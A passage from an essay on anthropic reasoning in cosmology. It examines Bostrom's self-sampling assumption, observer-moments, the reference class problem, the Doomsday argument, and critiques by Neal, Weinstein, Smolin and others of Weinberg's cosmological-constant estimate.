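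WAP is consistent with this. The standard objection is that our low-entropy region is far larger than life needs. Small fluctuations are so much more common than large ones that, if Boltzmann were right, nearly all observers would live in small ones, even though a large one holds more observers. By SSA, his theory therefore makes what we see extremely improbable. Bostrom calculates that even someone who began 99.999999% sure of it, against a rival theory in which entropy is low throughout the universe, should give it up. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar had thought Boltzmann's defenders could reasonably reply that the theory does allow for *some* large regions. That is true, but it shows only that the theory is compatible with our observations, as nearly every theory is in a Big World.

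The same chapter applies SSA to traffic. Drivers often think that the next lane is moving faster, and a 1999 article in *Nature* attributed this to illusions. Bostrom points out that slow lanes tend to be slow because they have more cars in them. A driver picked at random is therefore more likely to be in the slow lane, and to be right that the next lane is faster.

### Observer-moments

Bostrom describes SSA as provisional from the outset. In chapter 10, *Observation Selection Theory*, he replaces the observer with the "observer-moment", a brief stretch of an observer's life. People can be unsure what time it is as well as who they are, and both kinds of uncertainty can affect what they should believe. If a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, he should at any moment be two-thirds confident that he is in the first. Observer-moments also let an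 observer use different reference classes at different times, which Bostrom needs to avoid some paradoxical results of SSA.

He then turns the revised rule into a formula, the observation equation. In simplified notation, the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is:

P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w) / N(w)

The sum runs over every possible observer-moment for which both h and e are true. For each one, w is the possible world it belongs to, P(w) is the prior probability of that world, and N(w) is the number of observer-moments from the reference class in that world. The constant γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by N(w) prevents a world from gaining probability merely because it has more observers.

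With one moment per person and everyone in the same reference class, the formula gives the earlier answer about the beards. Heads has a prior of 1/2, and two of its three observers have black beards, so it contributes 2 × (1/2)/3 = 1/3. Tails contributes 1 × (1/2)/3 = 1/6. The odds are two to one in favor of heads, so the probability of heads is 2/3.

One of Bostrom's tests for this theory is that it should still yield WAP and SAP as special cases. The equation does not determine who belongs in the reference class, so that has to be decided before anyone can calculate N(w).

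## Whether the self-sampling assumption supplies the missing content

The self-sampling assumption has content that the weak anthropic principle lacks, but that is no reason to accept it. Weinstein (2005), in *Anthropic reasoning and typicality in multiverse cosmology and string theory*, argues that anthropic predictions in cosmology depend on an extra assumption of this sort that nobody has justified.

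### Weinstein's two readings

The phrase "our presence as observers" in Carter's general statement can mean *our* presence or the presence of observers of any kind. Weinstein calls these readings WAP1 and WAP2 and considers both "incontrovertibly true". He says most anthropic arguments use WAP2.

But WAP2 only narrows the field to universes that contain observers. If a constant takes very many values across those universes, each value has a tiny probability, and WAP2 gives no reason to expect one over another. Physicists get a prediction by adding an assumption of typicality. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin's version, the "principle of mediocrity", is that we are typical among observers and should expect to measure a value within, say, the 95% range of the distribution. Weinstein points out that if the measurement falls outside that range, either the theory or the assumption may be wrong.

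He imagines a "Googolverse" with 10^100 sorts of universe. Observers can live in 10^5 of them, but most observers are adaptable Aliens, and Humans can live in only 17, including ours. The constants we measure are normal for those 17 sorts but unusual among the 10^5. A physicist who compares our measurements with those of all observers will conclude that the theory has failed to explain them, while one who compares them only with those of Humans will conclude that it has succeeded, though WAP2 is true in both cases.

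Bostrom can accept this diagnosis, since he gave up WAP because it was too weak. SSA also avoids a difficulty with the 95% rule that Weinstein mentions, which is that a flat distribution has no typical values. Rolling a four is evidence that a die has a four on every face rather than being a fair one, even though four is not a typical roll of a fair die, and SSA needs only comparisons of that kind.

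The Googolverse is still awkward for him. Suppose, to simplify, that all 100,000 habitable sorts hold equally many observers and that the observers in the 17 sorts are all Human. Compare the Googolverse theory with a rival on which every universe is like ours. If the reference class is all observers, the Googolverse theory gives our observations a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the evidence favours the rival by 100,000 to one. If the class is Humans only, the evidence favours the rival by 17 to one.

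Weinstein prefers WAP1, which needs no reference class. He would describe our situation in as much detail as possible and take all of it as given, including the measured constants. But if E is what we observe, then for every theory T that allows E at all:

P(E | E & T) = 1

No such theory can then fit E better than another. Weinstein accepts this, and asks why anyone would expect to reason inductively from a single data point. That view is defensible for multiverse theories, but in a Big World it would also apply to the microwave background, since every theory of its temperature allows our reading. Weinstein thinks ordinary statistics is unaffected, because it treats an observer's measurements as random, not the observer. This helps an astronomer who knows where they are, but not someone who might be a freak observer.

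### When the reference class matters

Neal writes out what SSA implies for two theories A and B. Let d be the number of observers who have exactly your evidence, and n the number in the reference class. Then:

P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = [(d_A / n_A) / (d_B / n_B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If the reference class contained only people with your evidence, d and n would be equal and you could never learn anything, so the class has to be wider. In the temperature example, it hardly matters how much wider. Neal agrees that the answer is the same whether the class is humans or all intelligent observers, because freak observers are a tiny minority of both.

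The Doomsday argument starts from the fact that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you are a thousand times more likely to have that birth rank if there will be 200 billion humans in all than if there will be 200 trillion. This shifts the odds by a factor of a thousand towards the smaller total, whatever odds you had assigned based on risks such as asteroids and wars.

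Neal considers this absurd because the answer changes with the reference class. If we count intellectual communities instead of people, the same reasoning makes colonisation more likely. Humanity once had many separate communities and would have many again if civilisation collapsed, whereas a species that spread across the galaxy would probably stay in contact and form only one.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many people are content to leave to individual judgement. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, does not express beliefs about the world, so it should not affect them. Moving to observer-moments still leaves a choice of reference class and, as the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, gives people more options. This protects SSA from counterexamples but makes it less of a constraint. Neal's objection is strong against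 the Doomsday argument but weak against the use for which Bostrom introduced SSA.

### Neal's alternative

Neal would drop both the self-sampling assumption and the reference class. He proposes full non-indexical conditioning, in which you condition on everything you remember, however trivial, but treat it only as evidence that *someone* with those memories exists.

He describes an experiment with an unknown number of subjects, N, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. Each subject sits alone and tosses a coin three times. You are a subject, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that N is 20 is 6.9%. That is wrong, because your particular sequence should not matter. The relevant evidence is that the experimenters recruited you, which is more likely the more subjects there are. This makes the probability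 of each N proportional to N, so the probability that N is 20 is 20/210, or 9.5%.

Neal's method gets the same answer without using the word "I". It conditions on the fact that some subject got heads, tails, tails and also has your age, your hair colour and all your other traits. The chance that a given subject matches you in every detail is tiny, so the chance that at least one of N subjects does is almost exactly N times as large. The probability of each N is again proportional to N.

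The method also deals with freak observers, if the universe is not too big. Someone with all your memories, including the 2.7 K reading, is far more likely to exist if the reading is correct. This would fail only if there were many people with your other memories, some of whom got a misleading reading. Neal estimates that there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of human memories, and at most 10^42 observers in the observable universe. The whole universe would have to be about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the observable part before you could expect a duplicate of your memories.

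A Big World is by definition so large that someone in it almost certainly has your memories whatever the true temperature is, so Neal's method fails for the same reason "someone observes 2.7 K" did. Neal admits that it fails in an infinite universe and suggests ignoring infinity for now. He doubts that the difference between a vast universe and an infinite one could matter to conclusions about our surroundings. He may be right, but if he is not, his method fails where SSA still works, since SSA can handle any finite number of observers, although it has its own trouble with infinity.

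Neal's method also has a drawback in smaller universes, where it gives the same results as SSA combined with the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours theories with many observers. Bostrom rejects SIA because of a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Two theories fit the data equally well, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other ten. Under SIA, the philosopher can favour the first theory at odds of a trillion to one without doing any experiment. Neal thinks this preference may be justified when the theories differ only in how densely observers fill a universe of a given size, but that no clear conclusion is possible when they differ in the size of the universe.

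Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, took Neal's paper as their inspiration and ended up disagreeing with it. They imagine a woman, Alice, who knows only that she exists and wants to estimate the chance that life arises on a habitable planet. She starts with no idea even of its order of magnitude. By Neal's method, her existence makes her 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues find this presumptuous, and add a second factor:

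P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

The first factor on the right is Neal's, and it grows with the number of observers. The second comes from SSA and equals one divided by that number, so the two cancel. Alice's existence is then evidence only against values so low that there would probably be no observers.

Brewer and colleagues therefore reinstate SSA. They also conclude that the reference class does not affect substantive results if it is large enough for the question. For example, Alice's being Welsh is evidence about the Welsh share of the British population. Widening the class from Britain to the whole world multiplies the likelihood by Britain's share of the world population, but does not change what she learns about the Welsh share.

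This is true if her prior beliefs about the two shares are independent. If they are not, an extra term appears, as an appendix to the paper shows, and Brewer and colleagues say that dependence is the norm in such problems. They also consider only how to estimate unknown quantities, whereas the Googolverse problem is to compare rival models. They have reduced the reference class problem but not removed it.

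### Observers, balls and universes

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, renews Earman's complaint that nothing in this reasoning is special to observers. Leslie imagined an experiment that gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know which century it is, SSA gives a probability of 5,000/5,003 that it is the later one. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three in one group and 5,000 in another. If you are holding one of the balls and don't know which group it came from, the same reasoning gives the same probability that it came from the larger group.

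The arithmetic does not need observers, and Brewer and colleagues make the same point about rocks. But if SSA is a special case of a sound general rule, it is sound too. Burock's more serious objection is that the general rule may not be sound, because the right answer depends on how the selection works. Suppose one box holds a single marble and another holds a hundred. If someone picks a box by tossing a coin and then shows you a marble from it, the marble is equally likely to have come from either box. If they draw at random from all 101 marbles, it almost certainly came from the fuller box.

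One can ask how a marble was drawn, but SSA is meant for cases with no draw. Burock would do without SSA. He treats "I observe myself" as a precondition of inquiry rather than as evidence, and relies instead on measurements such as those of the microwave background. He says these clearly discriminate between theories, but whether they do so in a Big World is the point in dispute.

The Notre Dame reviewer agrees with Bostrom that indexical evidence solves the problem of freak observers, but finds this solution hard to reconcile with his second chapter. If we should always use the more specific evidence, we should use "*this* universe permits life" rather than "some universe permits life". Other universes do not make it more likely that this one permits life, so fine-tuning would not be evidence for a multiverse. Bostrom can reply, from that same chapter, that our evidence is that *we* are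 in a life-permitting universe, which a larger collection of universes can make more probable.

The reviewer goes further and argues that we should not always use the more specific evidence. In the reviewer's example, a demographer reads that three named film stars died this week and estimates the death rate among stars. The reviewer says the rate is independent of those particular deaths, so using the names would spoil the estimate. This seems to be a mistake. If each of n stars has the same chance r of dying in a week, the probability that exactly those three die is r³(1 − r)^(n−3). The probability that exactly three die, whoever they are, is the same expression multiplied by the number of possible trios. That number does not depend on r, so both pieces of evidence support the same death rate.

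Azhar and Linnemann object that WAP lacks a physical definition of an observer, but the same objection applies to SSA. The probability of life and the fraction of observers who see a certain thing are not well defined in a purely cosmological theory without added theories of chemistry and biology. One application of Azhar and Linnemann's own principle requires carbon-12 nuclei to be stable, so the strong nuclear force must outweigh the electric repulsion between protons. With the strong force at its actual strength, the constant that measures the electric force could be at most about 16 times its actual value, or about 6 times if sulphur-32 must also be stable.

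These are limits, not probabilities, and Azhar and Linnemann deliberately leave open what it means to "expect" an observation. Their principle improves on WAP but cannot replace SSA, because it cannot favour 2.7 K over 3.1 K in a Big World. The difficulty they raise matters less in a Big World, because ordinary observers outnumber freak ones on any reasonable definition of "observer". It matters much more when a prediction depends on how many observers each universe contains.

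### Weinberg's estimate of the cosmological constant

The physicist Steven Weinberg made the best-known prediction of that kind in 1987. The cosmological constant is, roughly, the energy of empty space, and a positive value makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Physicists had no theoretical reason to expect it to be small, and it could have been about 10^120 times larger. Weinberg assumed that it varies between universes while everything else stays the same. If it is too large, matter flies apart before galaxies can form, and he assumed that life requires galaxies. Smolin (2004), in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, gives the resulting upper limit as about 200 times the present density of matter. Astronomers later measured a positive value roughly a hundredth of that limit.

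Weinberg and his colleagues then assumed that we are typical observers. They weighted each universe by the fraction of its matter that ends up in galaxies, as a stand-in for the number of observers. The chance of a cosmological constant as small as ours, or smaller, was then 5% or 12%, depending on technical assumptions, so our value is a little low but not surprising.

Smolin objects that the upper limit on the constant has nothing to do with life. It follows from the fact that there are galaxies, and a robot or a disembodied spirit could derive it. Had the constant turned out to be far above the limit, physicists would have looked for a mistake in their account of how galaxies form rather than question the multiverse. The objection seems right, and it puts the limit in the same class as Hoyle's carbon prediction. But it does not count against SSA, because deriving the limit does not require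 SSA.

Weinberg's percentages for the cosmological constant do use the self-sampling assumption. Smolin replies that they are sensitive to what is assumed to vary between universes. If the size of the early universe's density fluctuations also varies, galaxies can form despite a larger constant, and the chance of a value as small as ours falls from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 10,000. He concludes that the principle of mediocrity is unreliable. But he has changed the theory of which universes exist, and any rule for weighing evidence should give different likelihoods for different theories. The example shows that Weinberg's estimate depends on unsettled physics.

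Smolin also objects to assuming that he is typical of anything, since he does not live in the most populous city or country or belong to the largest ethnic group. These facts are consistent with SSA. The most populous country has less than a fifth of the world's people, so under SSA a person who knew only that should expect to live somewhere else. Smolin himself needs an assumption of this kind. To test a multiverse theory, he proposes finding a property that nearly all its life-bearing universes share and assuming that ours is a typical one.

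Trotta and Starkman (2006), in *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, keep the physics fixed but change what they count, weighting each universe by the maximum number of observations its inhabitants could ever make. In a universe with a positive cosmological constant, an observer can collect only a finite amount of energy, and the temperature has a minimum, which determines the least energy an observation requires. A smaller constant increases the energy an observer can collect and lowers the minimum temperature, so more observations are possible.

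The most probable values are then very close to the smallest possible one. If observers start collecting energy when their universe is as old as ours is now, the chance of a constant at least as large as ours is 9 × 10^−6. If they start ten times later, it is 4 × 10^−12. Our value was slightly low under Weinberg's weighting but is far too high under this one. Trotta and Starkman claim only that nothing in the anthropic principle rules out their weighting, not that it is the right one.

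This is a harder problem for SSA, since Bostrom himself moved from counting observers to counting moments of their lives. His partial answer is that nearly all the observations Trotta and Starkman count take place in the remote future, when the universe is very cold, and we know that ours do not. Once the evidence includes that fact, the future observations no longer favour universes with a tiny constant. But our early date then becomes very improbable on the theory as a whole, which is the Doomsday problem again.

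Neal criticises the self-sampling assumption (SSA) itself. He supposes that string theory allows 10^500 sets of physical laws, that 10^10 of them permit intelligent life, and that 10^6 of those fit everything you remember. The comparison is between a multiverse in which all 10^500 sets are realised and a theory that permits a single, known set, which fits your memories. Under SSA the odds for the multiverse are 10^6/10^10, or 1 in 10,000, because lifeless universes do not count. By Neal's method they are 10^6/10^500, which is effectively zero. Neal adds that his method uses only the range of values compatible with your memories, not the range compatible with life, which is central to Weinberg's argument.

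Neal then changes the rival theory so that mathematics permits only one of the 10^500 sets of laws, but nobody knows which. His method now treats the two theories as equally likely, while SSA favours the multiverse by 10^490 to one. Neal finds SSA's result unreasonable, since physicists might still discover that the laws are unique. But most of that number comes from the leftover ratio in Earman's calculation. A single set of laws picked blindly from the list would permit life with a probability of 10^−490, whereas the multiverse is certain to contain life somewhere. Anyone who rejects the result has to explain why the existence of life should not count against the theory that makes it improbable. Neal's explanation is that the expected number of universes like ours is the same under both theories, but this relies on the same preference for larger numbers as the presumptuous philosopher's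 argument.
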